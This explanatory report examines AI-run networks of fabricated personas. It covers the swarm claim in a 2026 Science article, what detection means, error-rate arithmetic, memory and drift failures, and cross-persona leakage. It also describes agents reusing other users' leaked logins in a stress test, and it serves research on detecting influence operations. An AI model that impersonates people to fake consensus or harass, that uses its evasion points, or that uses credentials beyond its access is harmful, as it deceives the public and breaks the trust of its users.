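# Running many fabricated personas at once: consistency, detection and the evidence so far

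## What a persona network is and the ways it can be found out

A persona is a fabricated person presented online as real, with a name, a life story and one or more accounts. The person, team or AI system that controls a persona is its operator, and several personas with the same operator form a persona network. Operators have used these networks to push political causes, make products look popular, harass people and steal from them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a persona's posts, so a single operator can try to run many personas at once for weeks or months. How well that works depends on what the operator has to maintain and who is trying to detect the network.

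Before language models, people ran fabricated personas by hand. A sockpuppet was an account someone ran under a false name, and a troll farm was an office of paid staff who ran sockpuppets in shifts. The best-known troll farm was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it had about 80 people targeting the United States, in an operation that spent more than $1.2 million a month.

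### What an operator has to keep up

By 2010 the US Air Force had put out a tender for software that would let one user run ten personas, each with a background, a history and supporting details, according to Dark Reading's *Air Force seeks fake online social media identities*. Running personas like these has four main requirements. As an invented example, suppose one operator runs Carol, a retired teacher in Leeds, and Dev, a nurse in Ohio.

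Carol needs a consistent memory. If she was a widow in March, she cannot complain about her husband in June, and she has to remember what she told each person as well as her original biography. Dev must not know what somebody confided to Carol. If he does, that is called cross-persona leakage, and it is hard to prevent when one person or model runs both accounts. The two also need distinct styles, because stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, can point to a common author, and a language model may keep its own habits whatever role it plays. Both also need plausible activity. Carol should rarely post at four in the morning Leeds time, and she should have something to talk about besides the cause.

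Staff at the Internet Research Agency allegedly worked shifts so that they could post during American hours, and took American holidays off, according to Gizmodo's summary of the US charges against the agency. They also received advice on which hours suited liberal and conservative readers across the time difference, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Target USA*. Human staff produce some plausible behaviour without trying, because they sleep and, more or less, remember what they have posted. A language model can write in many registers and never tires, but an account that never rests looks odd, and the model's only memory of earlier posts is what the operator's software supplies.

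Even a careful operator leaves a pattern, because the personas serve a common purpose. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026), investigators usually look for it by searching for activity so similar across accounts that independent people would be unlikely to produce it. Personas that never agreed on anything would escape that search, but they would be no use to the operator.

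### The swarm claim

The Science article is also the source of the most discussed claim about where persona networks are heading. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents (an agent being a model that can operate software and carry out tasks by itself) that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
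2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what people reply;
4. runs with minimal human oversight;
5. can deploy across platforms.

Troll farms already run coordinated, lasting identities on several platforms. An automated network would adapt faster and need almost no people to run it.

Schroeder and colleagues try to separate documented trends from projections. The documented trends include deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound of real people) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India and the United States, and fabricated news outlets that now influence public debates. They also cite the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that repeats its articles across hundreds of web domains, apparently to get them into language models' training data, and laboratory work in which language models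 shifted deep-seated beliefs. None of these examples is a swarm, since deepfakes, for example, have no memory and a website without visitors holds no conversations.

The thousands of coordinated personas, the millions of small experiments a swarm would use to tune its messages, and the resulting damage to democracy are all projections, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call the pathways to harm conditional claims. In their preprint, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), they wrote that a single adversary "can" operate thousands of AI personas. They changed this to the more cautious "could" in the version published in *Science*.

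Some of the co-authors have gone further elsewhere. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Gary Marcus called the danger "not hypothetical" and cited the US Department of Justice's July 2024 announcement that it had disrupted a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 accounts on X that impersonated Americans. The bot farm was a persona network, but its size doesn't show whether the accounts adapted on their own or remembered anyone they had talked to. Filippo Menczer wrote in The Conversation in February 2026 that these tactics are already in use. Booth, Schroeder and Kunst (2026) were more cautious in *Experts warn of threat to democracy from ‘AI bot swarms’*, an interview for The Guardian, saying that swarms could be deployed at scale in time for the 2028 US presidential election.

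Much of the disagreement goes away once the levels of automation are separated. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) ranks them from lowest to highest. At the lowest level, people use models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, people still largely direct the campaign, but through coordinated personas with different identities. At higher levels, agents respond to engagement and change their messages or targets with less supervision. At the highest, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. A persona network needs only the second level. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect hybrids of people and models first. That judgement should be weighed against *Iran and China create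 first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a September 2026 report in The Indian Express, which describes campaigns in which hundreds of agents opened and filled fake accounts with minimal human interaction.

### What words alone could do

People who worry about advanced AI often ask what a system could do if it could only send text. Persona networks are one of the more concrete answers. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) says the personas "don't march in the streets or storm the polls", and singles out the danger of synthetic consensus, the false impression that everyone agrees.

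A persona network can change people's opinions even if no single message is especially persuasive. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence. They add that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many pooled judgements to beat an expert's, depends on those judgements being independent. A reader who sees a hundred posts from apparent strangers may reasonably but wrongly count them as a hundred opinions, though the same posts from one account would count as one. The four requirements matter so much to the threat because personas that visibly share a memory or a voice no longer look like separate people.

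Whether it works on real electorates is much less certain. Schroeder and colleagues themselves report that in the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame part of this on the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI would relieve. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout would not necessarily detect. This is a fair argument about what would happen, but not a measurement. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves their effect on public opinion an open question.

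Harassment is different because it doesn't have to change anyone's mind to work. If a thousand personas abuse a journalist until she stops writing, the operator has succeeded, even if an investigator exposes every account a month later.

An AI that acts only through words would still need accounts to post from. Those accounts have sign-up times, addresses and devices, which leave traces that better writing doesn't hide.

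### Four meanings of "detected"

Claims that AI personas do or do not "get detected" can mean any of four things:

- somebody recognises the text as machine-written;
- somebody recognises the identity as false, so that Carol of Leeds turns out not to exist;
- somebody links the account to others, which means showing that one operator runs them both;
- somebody traces the network to its operator, by name or at least by organisation.

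These are separate findings, and an investigator can reach one without the others. The Internet Research Agency's staff, for example, wrote their posts themselves, so a flawless machine-text detector (a method that estimates whether a language model wrote a text) would have flagged none of them, even though the identities were false. American prosecutors named the agency as the operator in February 2018, when they charged thirteen Russians and three companies (U.S. Department of Justice, *Grand jury indicts thirteen Russian individuals and three Russian companies*). They accused no American of knowingly taking part, which is consistent with the personas' contacts believing they were real but doesn't show whether any of them had private suspicions. The prosecutors also didn't claim that the scheme changed the result of the 2016 election, so even a network with a named operator may have had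 little effect.

Real people also publish text that a model helped write. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that they used Grammarly, OpenAI's o3 and Claude to improve the language of their manuscript. If a detector flagged it, the result would correctly indicate a model's involvement but not whether the authors exist. As more real people write with a model's help, evidence that a model wrote something becomes less useful for judging who posted it.

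### Who is watching, and what they can see

The people a persona addresses see the least: a profile, a conversation and perhaps some old posts. Schroeder and colleagues note that users often cannot tell a sophisticated bot from genuine activity. But unlike a passive reader, someone talking to a persona can ask it questions.

Moderators and long-standing members of a community, such as a forum, see a persona over months and know the community's subject. Local knowledge can also help a good deal in detecting personas. Language models have had little training text in many African languages, and Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that the resulting factual and cultural errors can make synthetic personas easier to identify. The same shortage weakens automated moderation in those languages, so human readers who know the place are better able to spot the personas.

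Platforms can compare logins, devices and timing across thousands of accounts, using data the public can't see. But they also have a reason not to look too hard for fake accounts, which can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures will be enough.

Model providers, the companies that run language models on their servers, can see what an operator asks a model to write, and sometimes more, such as the internal reporting described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. They see none of this if the operator downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines.

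Among outside investigators, academics and journalists work from public posts and whatever data a platform chooses to share. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to encourage better access for them. Prosecutors and intelligence services can obtain private records, so they are better placed to name an operator.

No one in this list sees the whole network. A platform may link forty accounts without knowing whether a model wrote their posts, while the model's provider has the drafts but doesn't know where they were posted.

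### How to read an error rate

Every detection method misses some fake accounts and flags some genuine ones. Recall is the share of fake accounts that a method finds, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. The base rate is the share of all the accounts examined that are fake.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 1% of them are fake. It runs a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

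| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All accounts | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

The detector sounds excellent, and yet most of the accounts it flags belong to real people. Its precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

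Precision is low mainly because so few accounts are fake. The same detector would have a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half fake, but only about 8% on a platform where one account in a thousand is fake. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate of 1%, it would have to wrongly flag only about one genuine account in a thousand without losing any recall. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test accounts were fake.

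At the same error rate, linking accounts can produce many more false positives than checking them one at a time, because it tests pairs. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. A method that compared them all and wrongly linked only one unrelated pair in a million would still produce about 500,000 false links.

False positives also harm real users, who may lose their accounts. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can attack genuine opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots. Real grassroots campaigns are at particular risk because their supporters, like persona networks, post similar things in sudden bursts.

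Nobody can directly measure recall, the share of fake accounts that a method finds, on a live platform, because nobody knows how many fakes the platform holds. Researchers instead measure it on collections that they have labelled or planted themselves, and a labelled collection contains only the fakes that somebody had already recognised.

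## Keeping one persona's memory and life story consistent

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so a persona named Carol can seem to remember telling a neighbour that she is a widow only if the operator's software supplies that fact again before the model writes her reply.

Developers of conversational agents have three main ways to keep a persona's memory consistent. The simplest is to put the whole history into the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. This loses nothing, but the history can outgrow the window. The second is to keep a running summary. When the conversation gets long, the model condenses the older part into a few paragraphs, which replace it in the context window. The third is to save old messages, or facts extracted from them, in an external store and retrieve the few entries that seem relevant to each new message.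 The search can work by meaning as well as by keyword, so a question about Carol's husband can turn up a message in which she wrote only "widow".

*A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) tested its own design against a model that received the entire dialogue, one that retrieved chunks of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and three structured stores called LangMem, Zep and Mem0. A persona also needs a fixed description of its name, age, job and temperament. An operator that Anthropic exposed in 2025 kept structured records of this kind.

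### Where the life story breaks

When retrieval fails, the reply can still be fluent. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces one case through a history of 45 chat sessions and about 78,000 words. The user had mentioned three doctors in sessions on three consecutive days in May. A simple system searched the history, read ten sessions, and answered that there was no record of any doctor's visit. None of the three relevant sessions was among the ten, so no model could have answered correctly from them. A persona such as Carol could likewise deny having the hip operation she had complained about all spring.

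Summaries lose details. The makers of MemPalace, a memory product, advertised thirtyfold compression with no loss of information. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) describes an independent audit in which the system found the right material for 96.6% of test questions when it used the original wording and 84.2% when it used the compressed text. A summary of Carol's year would probably mention that she is a widow but leave out the dog's name, which a friend might ask about.

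No description can cover a whole life, either. If someone asks Carol where she first taught and her description doesn't say, the model will supply a plausible school. Unless the software saves that answer, the model may supply a different school later. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *PICON* when they spent entire interviews on one topic, such as a persona's job. Some personas answered freely, then contradicted themselves when later questions returned to details missing from their profiles. Others became evasive. Personas with broader profiles did better. This part of the study used only one persona per system, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

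A persona's details also go out of date as time passes. A record that puts Carol's age at 67 becomes wrong on her birthday, and the software can't learn from old messages that it snowed in Leeds this morning. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a test of whether systems drop outdated facts. It requires answers that combine information from several sessions and leave out anything no longer valid. This is easier when somebody announces the change in conversation ("I've moved to York"). If nobody mentions Carol's birthday, the software has to work out her new age from the date.

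### Drift towards the model's own manner

A model can get every fact about a persona right and still stop sounding like that persona. In persona drift, the model's replies gradually depart from the character it was told to play. A scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026) describes characters that start well and then fall into "a generic AI tone".

In an early measurement published in 2024, Li and co-authors found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Li's group suggested that attention decay was the cause. A model uses attention to weigh earlier text when choosing its next word, and as the conversation grows, the original instructions make up less and less of what it weighs.

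Training may add to this, because developers reward models for being agreeable and helpful, which doesn't suit some characters. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* that models playing depressed patients tend to act "cured" after a few turns of sympathetic conversation.

Newer models still drift from their personas. Leins and colleagues had four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, with the persona speaking in half of the turns. After every four turns, four judge models that had not seen the persona's instructions rated the latest stretch for 18 symptoms, out of a possible 54 points. The average score fell in every version of the test. Without any reminder, it dropped from 27.5 to 7.6.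 It ended at about 11 with a generic reminder and about 13 when the full description was repeated during the conversation. The best result, 18.9, came when another model compared the persona's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and wrote a specific correction.

That is a large effect, but I would not read it as the rate at which Carol falls apart.<br>

Leins and colleagues left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found negligible drift in them, and an unremarkable retired teacher is closer to those than to a student with pronounced symptoms. The study also had no human comparison, and a real student might show fewer symptoms as a chat goes on. The drift built up within single conversations, so it is a bigger problem for a long private exchange than for a series of separate posts, where the persona description can be put in the model's context window again before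 each post.

In two other studies, models did not always drift steadily towards their default manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models on a coding session of 1,242 turns. Drift was common but varied greatly between models, often appeared early instead of accumulating, and survived compaction, in which software replaces older conversation with a summary. Nobody had asked the models to play a character, so the drift was in the assistant's own manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open-weight models and found that talk about therapy and philosophy often pulled them away from their usual assistant manner, while coding left them stable. The subject of a conversation may therefore matter as much as its length.

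### How good the memory is

LoCoMo, from 2024, is one of two tests that dominate research on long conversational memory. *Hippocampus* (2026) reports that LoCoMo's developers had pairs of model-run agents talk to each other using persona profiles and timelines of life events, and that people then corrected the dialogues for consistency. The version that *AMA* (2026) describes has ten conversations, averaging 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each, and 1,540 questions about them.

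LoCoMo scores are hard to trust. *DolphinBench* (2026) cites an audit that found that the answer key was wrong for 99 of the 1,540 questions, so a perfect system with a faithful judge would score about 93.6%. The auditors also found that one judge model, in the configuration they tested, accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. According to *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, MemPalace's developers got their claimed 100% by retrieving so much that the model effectively had the whole conversation.

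LongMemEval-S is a longer benchmark, with 500 questions, each with a history of roughly 40 to 60 sessions and about 115,000 tokens. That is a reasonable size for one persona. If Carol wrote 1,040 messages of 60 words in six months, that would be about 62,000 words. *Chronos* (2026) reported 95.6%, or 478 correct answers. Chanhnourack, who works for the company that makes the system he tested, got 479 and 475 in two runs. He had tuned the system on the same 500 questions, and when the same judge marked one set of answers again, three verdicts changed. The two systems score about the same, around 95%.

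Finding the right passage is no longer the main difficulty for systems at this level. Chanhnourack's retrieval supplied every session needed for 462 of the 470 answerable questions, but his best run answered 452 of them correctly. A much weaker model, given the same material, answered 93 of the full 500 correctly. The lowest score for *Chronos*, 88.7%, was on questions that required combining several sessions. *UTILMEM* (2026) likewise found a consistent gap between having access to a memory and using it well in a reply.

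These tests mostly measure how well an assistant remembers a user's life, but Carol has to remember her own. The closest questions in LongMemEval are about what the assistant said earlier, and both leading systems answered all of those correctly. But *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact somebody explicitly stated. The test doesn't cover how a particular person reasons or behaves.

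The questions that have no answer in the history come closest to the invented school. LongMemEval has 30, and Chanhnourack's best system correctly declined to answer 27 in one run and 25 in the other. LoCoMo has 446, but *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that a widely distributed version of the scoring code marks every response to nearly all of them as wrong, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) leaves them out because most of the methods it compares don't support them. Even a perfect score would only partly reassure an operator, because an assistant should admit that it has no record of something, while Carol can't say that about her first job.

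*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LongMemEval, doesn't fill these gaps because its 451 questions are about what agents have learned from working in particular web environments, not about conversations with people.

### Interrogating a persona

Consistency with a description and consistency with one's own earlier words are different things. Abdulhai and colleagues measured both, using a judge model:

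- prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a persona's lines that fit its original description;
- line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict no earlier line;
- Q&A consistency compares answers inferred from the dialogue so far with the answers that the description implies.

They tested three small open-weight models in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns, in which the models played students, patients and ordinary conversation partners. In open conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 on prompt-to-line. It almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines didn't fit the biography. Nobody talking to such a persona would notice, because only the operator has seen the biography. But if the software started the next session from the original description, the persona could contradict what it had said before.

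Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the Llama model for lines that fitted the description. Its prompt-to-line score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. The researchers left consistency across several sessions to future work and acknowledged that their measure may penalise a character for changing its mind for good reason.

Kim and colleagues set a harder test, borrowed from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. A questioning model asked ten basic questions and then forty follow-ups, each building on earlier answers. It checked some claims by web search and finally repeated the basic questions. They interviewed ten personas from each of eight systems and put 63 real people through the same 50 turns. The score for internal consistency combines two quantities:

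internal consistency = 2 × substantive × non-contradicting ÷ (substantive + non-contradicting)

"Substantive" is the share of turns that give a real answer, and "non-contradicting" is the share that don't contradict anything said earlier. A persona can't score well under this formula by refusing to talk. The table shows the results for people and five of the systems, along with the share of basic questions that got the same answer in a fresh session.

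| | Turns with a contradiction | Substantive answers | Same answer in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6% | 86% | not measured |
| Nemotron | 3% | 71% | 84% |
| DeepPersona | 2% | 62% | 92% |
| Human Simulacra | 12% | 74% | 87% |
| Character.ai | 25% | 81% | 55% |
| Consistent LLM | 4% | 20% | 31% |

No system matched people overall, but the better personas contradicted themselves less often than people did. Evasion explains only part of that, because even among substantive answers, the contradiction rate was roughly 4% for Nemotron and 3% for DeepPersona, against 7% for people. These personas stood out for how often they failed to give a real answer, but people on social media often ignore questions too.

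Consistent LLM, the model Abdulhai and colleagues trained, rarely contradicted itself under interrogation, mainly because it so often gave irrelevant answers. Comparing it with Nemotron, DeepPersona and Human Simulacra is somewhat unfair, since those ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model. Still, training that improved one measure of consistency clearly didn't produce a persona that could withstand questioning.

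Direct questions can also miss drift. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking a persona questions such as what motivates it at this stage of life, then calculating how far the answer has moved from its original one. But Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can keep describing their character correctly when asked, even as their spontaneous behaviour stops matching it. Someone trying to expose Carol may learn more from an hour of ordinary chat than from asking whether she is still a retired teacher.

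### What a small error rate comes to

Suppose Carol sends 40 messages a week for 26 weeks, or 1,040 in all, and each has a 0.1% chance of contradicting something she said earlier. If the chances are independent, the probability that she gets through six months without a contradiction is

0.999^1040 ≈ 0.35

Of 100 such personas, about 65 would slip at least once. The result depends heavily on the error rate, which nobody has measured for personas in ordinary use:

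| Chance of contradiction per message | Personas with no contradiction after 1,040 messages | Expected number of 100 that slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 35% | 65 |
| 1% | 0.003% | practically all |

The middle row is at least plausible. If one message in fifty depended on remembering a particular fact, and the system got 5% of those wrong, as the best systems do on LongMemEval, the error rate would be 0.1% per message. Some of those errors would be harmless lapses of memory, so the rate of contradictions would be lower.

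A single contradiction doesn't make Carol look fake, because real people contradict themselves too. The real people Kim and colleagues interviewed averaged about three contradictory turns in a 50-turn session. Interrogation provokes more contradictions than everyday posting does, and the model that judged the answers makes mistakes, but treating one contradiction as proof would still mean accusing many real people of being fake. The kind of contradiction is more informative. One persona in the study changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944, and another gave a wedding date years after its spouse had died. The study's score counts these the same as a muddled date.

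Somebody also has to notice the contradiction, and the two conflicting messages may be months apart and addressed to different people. If readers caught only one slip in twenty, they would catch about 5 of the 65 personas that slipped. Even readers who see both messages may disagree about whether they conflict. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked people to judge whether snippets of dialogue were consistent, pairs of raters agreed only about 70% of the time. An investigator who searches an account's whole history will find far more conflicts than its followers do, but the same search will also turn up contradictions in genuine accounts.

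The calculation's weakest assumption is that slips are independent. A wrong entry in Carol's store produces the same mistake every time the subject comes up. If slips came in bursts of five at the same average rate, only about 19 of the 100 personas would slip at all, but each of those would slip repeatedly and be easier to catch.

The risk may also grow with time, because each new message has more earlier ones to conflict with. At a constant rate, 12% of personas would last a year without a contradiction. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of earlier messages, with the same total risk over the first six months, fewer than 2% would. Kim and colleagues found only a slight decline in consistency as their interviews got longer, so the rate may be closer to constant. But 50 turns is a short test of what happens over a year.

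An error can also affect many personas at once when they run on the same software. If a faulty update gave the program the wrong date, all 100 might wish their followers a happy new year in March.

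## How knowledge leaks between personas run by one operator

A contradiction makes a single persona look odd, but leakage can link two personas even when each is perfectly consistent about its own life. Dev, the nurse in Ohio, might mention something that a neighbour in Leeds told only Carol, or share too many of Carol's habits.

Knowledge can leak between personas if the software searches one memory store for all of them or puts several in the same context window, or if the operator briefs them all with the same material. If one model invented all the personas, their lives can also resemble each other without any information passing between them. Most of the measurements come from assistants with real users, or from games and simulations, so they are better evidence of how leaks happen than of how often one would occur between Carol and Dev.

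### A shared memory store

If an operator keeps every persona's memories in one database that the software searches by meaning, one persona can retrieve another's memories. When someone asks the persona Dev how his dog is, for example, the closest match might be a note about the dog of another persona, Carol. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an innocent version of the same problem, in which a research group's assistant saves one scientist's preferred crystallography methods to a shared knowledge base, then reveals unpublished work by summarising them for a colleague.

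Searches of a shared store often return the wrong owner's material. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a search by meaning returned off-limits memories in 43.9% of the 164 tests where it should have withheld them. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, put 763 past logins from many users into one store. The search retrieved somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required.

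But the agents rarely acted on those logins. Misuse became common only in a stress test, where the store held none of the user's own logins and presented a stranger's as the user's. Seven agents used it in 80–94% of runs. A persona's memories may be closer to that stress test than to the ordinary case, because a note that reads only "the dog is limping again" could belong to any persona.

Naming the owner of each login cut the misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but each model also completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was clean. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users in which either separate stores or ownership checks could block the leak. Ordinary software engineering can therefore prevent such leaks, at least for facts that clearly belong to one persona.

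### Several characters in one context

Giving each persona a separate store doesn't prevent leaks if the software then puts Carol's and Dev's messages into one context window and asks the model to reply as Dev.

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations in which one model wrote both sides with conversations between two agents that each had only their own character's information. In one task, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, had to find a mutual friend. On a scale from 0 (the start of the conversation) to 1 (the end), the mutual friend's name first came up at 0.39 on average with separate agents. When one model wrote both parts, the average was 0.13, and a stranger seemed to guess the right name almost immediately.

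The models in that study, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, are long out of date, but the problem persists. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gave models scenes containing a fact that their character could not have heard, seen or understood. Each scene had two versions that differed only in this hidden fact, usually an object and a place. If the hidden place was a warehouse and the character mentioned it, that might be a leak or a guess, so Zhang subtracted the rate at which characters mentioned the other version's fact.

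Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech in a language they didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. For speech they couldn't hear and private messages they couldn't read, the rate was 72 points above guessing in each case. One scene marked some speech as inaudible to a character, who still described it as "some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Most of the models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could perceive, so misunderstanding explains little of the leakage.

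The leak also affected what characters did. When they had to choose which of two places to search, switching the hidden fact to one of them raised the share who chose it by 49 to 63 percentage points. A persona could likewise give itself away by acting on something it never mentions.

Proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main tests, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in one condition and 36 in another. But changing how the scene was laid out and described took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points. For the open-weight models, the leak disappeared when the model received only what its character could observe. *Staying In Character* (2026) proposes a similar limit on memory for characters from novels, who otherwise claim to know things that happened outside their part of the story.

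Casual conversation would probably bring out fewer leaks than Zhang's experiment did. In the experiment's short scenes, another character always asked about the hidden event, directly or indirectly, whereas nobody is likely to ask Dev what Carol's neighbour said. The leak was 82 points when the companion asked directly what somebody had said, and 50 when the companion only asked what to do next.

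### The same brief for everyone

Personas with separate memories still need some common instructions to push the same cause. Suppose the operator tells 100 personas that the council will close the Elm Road library on 3 May. If the closure isn't public yet, 100 apparent strangers learn of it on the same morning, and if the real date is 13 May, they all repeat the mistake.

A wrong date shared by several personas is better evidence of a common operator than a correct one, because people who look up the correct date separately will also agree. The shared mistake probably came from one source, but that could be a local newspaper or a campaign's own leaflet, so an investigator has to rule out a public source before blaming an operator.

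In the nearest experiment, a setting that Zhou and colleagues called Mindreaders, separate agents could see each other's goals and secrets. On cooperative tasks, they did about as well as a single model writing both sides, and significantly better than agents who had to find things out by talking. That gives an operator a reason to share information between personas. It doesn't show how often a shared brief exposes a network, because the researchers scored whether the characters reached their goals, not whether an outsider would have noticed anything strange. A model provider may not need to infer the brief, since it can sometimes see one prompt feeding several accounts.

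### The same model behind every persona

Two personas, Carol and Dev, can resemble each other even if no information has passed between them. An operator who asks one model to invent 100 people in 100 separate sessions might keep getting the same few names, jobs and childhood memories.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Elias appeared in 26.5% and a lighthouse in 51.2%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary English novels. Nearly half the stories combined a name, a job and a place from a list of 61 words, so the models were repeating something like a whole biography.

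Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the chance that two characters picked at random share a first name:

chance of a shared name = sum of c × (c − 1) over all names ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Across 20 models, the chance that two characters had the same first name averaged 7.3%. A network of 100 personas contains 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), so at that rate about 361 pairs would share a first name. Countermeasures cut the average to 0.4%, or about 20 pairs in a network of that size. Banning the most overused names didn't work, because other names became common instead and the share of names found in civil registers more than halved.

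Those calculations probably overstate the problem for a persona network. An operator who asks for a retired teacher from Leeds is unlikely to get a lighthouse keeper, and real people share first names too. Repeated details in a life story are harder to explain as coincidence. *Synonymix* (2026) generated life stories with an open-weight model. The facts differed, but several personas mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor". Asking for less probable stories didn't remove the resemblance. *PersonaBench* (2025) reports that models filling in blank profile templates often produce significant duplication, especially as the number of people grows.

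A set of personas can also be too narrow without containing any duplicates. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) describes ten personas from GPT-4o, each with a different job, but all were aged 27 to 50 and did white-collar work in technology, business or management. The study's coders found the personas believable, but a neighbourhood campaign made up entirely of such people would look odd.

Using several models would not necessarily solve this. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to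 0.82. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. They found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remained, but nobody had measured how similar human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

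Neither group disputes that models produce some answers more often than others. In the newer study, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. But this is weak evidence about whether personas would give the same opinion on a new tax, particularly when the operator has assigned their views. The results apply most directly to an operator who sends the same request to every persona.

The larger problem for investigators is that these resemblances suggest which model wrote the personas, but not who ran them. Two unrelated operators using the same model could both end up with a persona named Elias who restores clocks, and a novelist using it could end up with the same character.

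### Linking accounts by what they reveal

An investigator who already suspects Carol and Dev can compare their posts by hand. Finding them among thousands of accounts takes a method that works at scale. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built one that works from what people say about themselves, where stylometry works from how they write. It has four steps:

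1. Extract: a model reads an account's posts and summarises what they give away, such as a job, a city, interests and chance remarks.
2. Search: software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then finds the closest summaries among thousands of other accounts.
3. Reason: a model compares the closest candidates with the original and either picks one or declines to.
4. Calibrate: each match gets a confidence score, and the method reports only those above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false links but lower recall, which here is the share of accounts with a true match that the method links correctly.

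The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them on Hacker News, a technology forum, so the correct matches were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match the accounts and profiles again, searching among about 89,000 accounts. The full method found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4%, and an older technique that compared fixed lists of attributes found 0.1%. In a separate test with the same number of accounts, the method with reasoning found 33.0%, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

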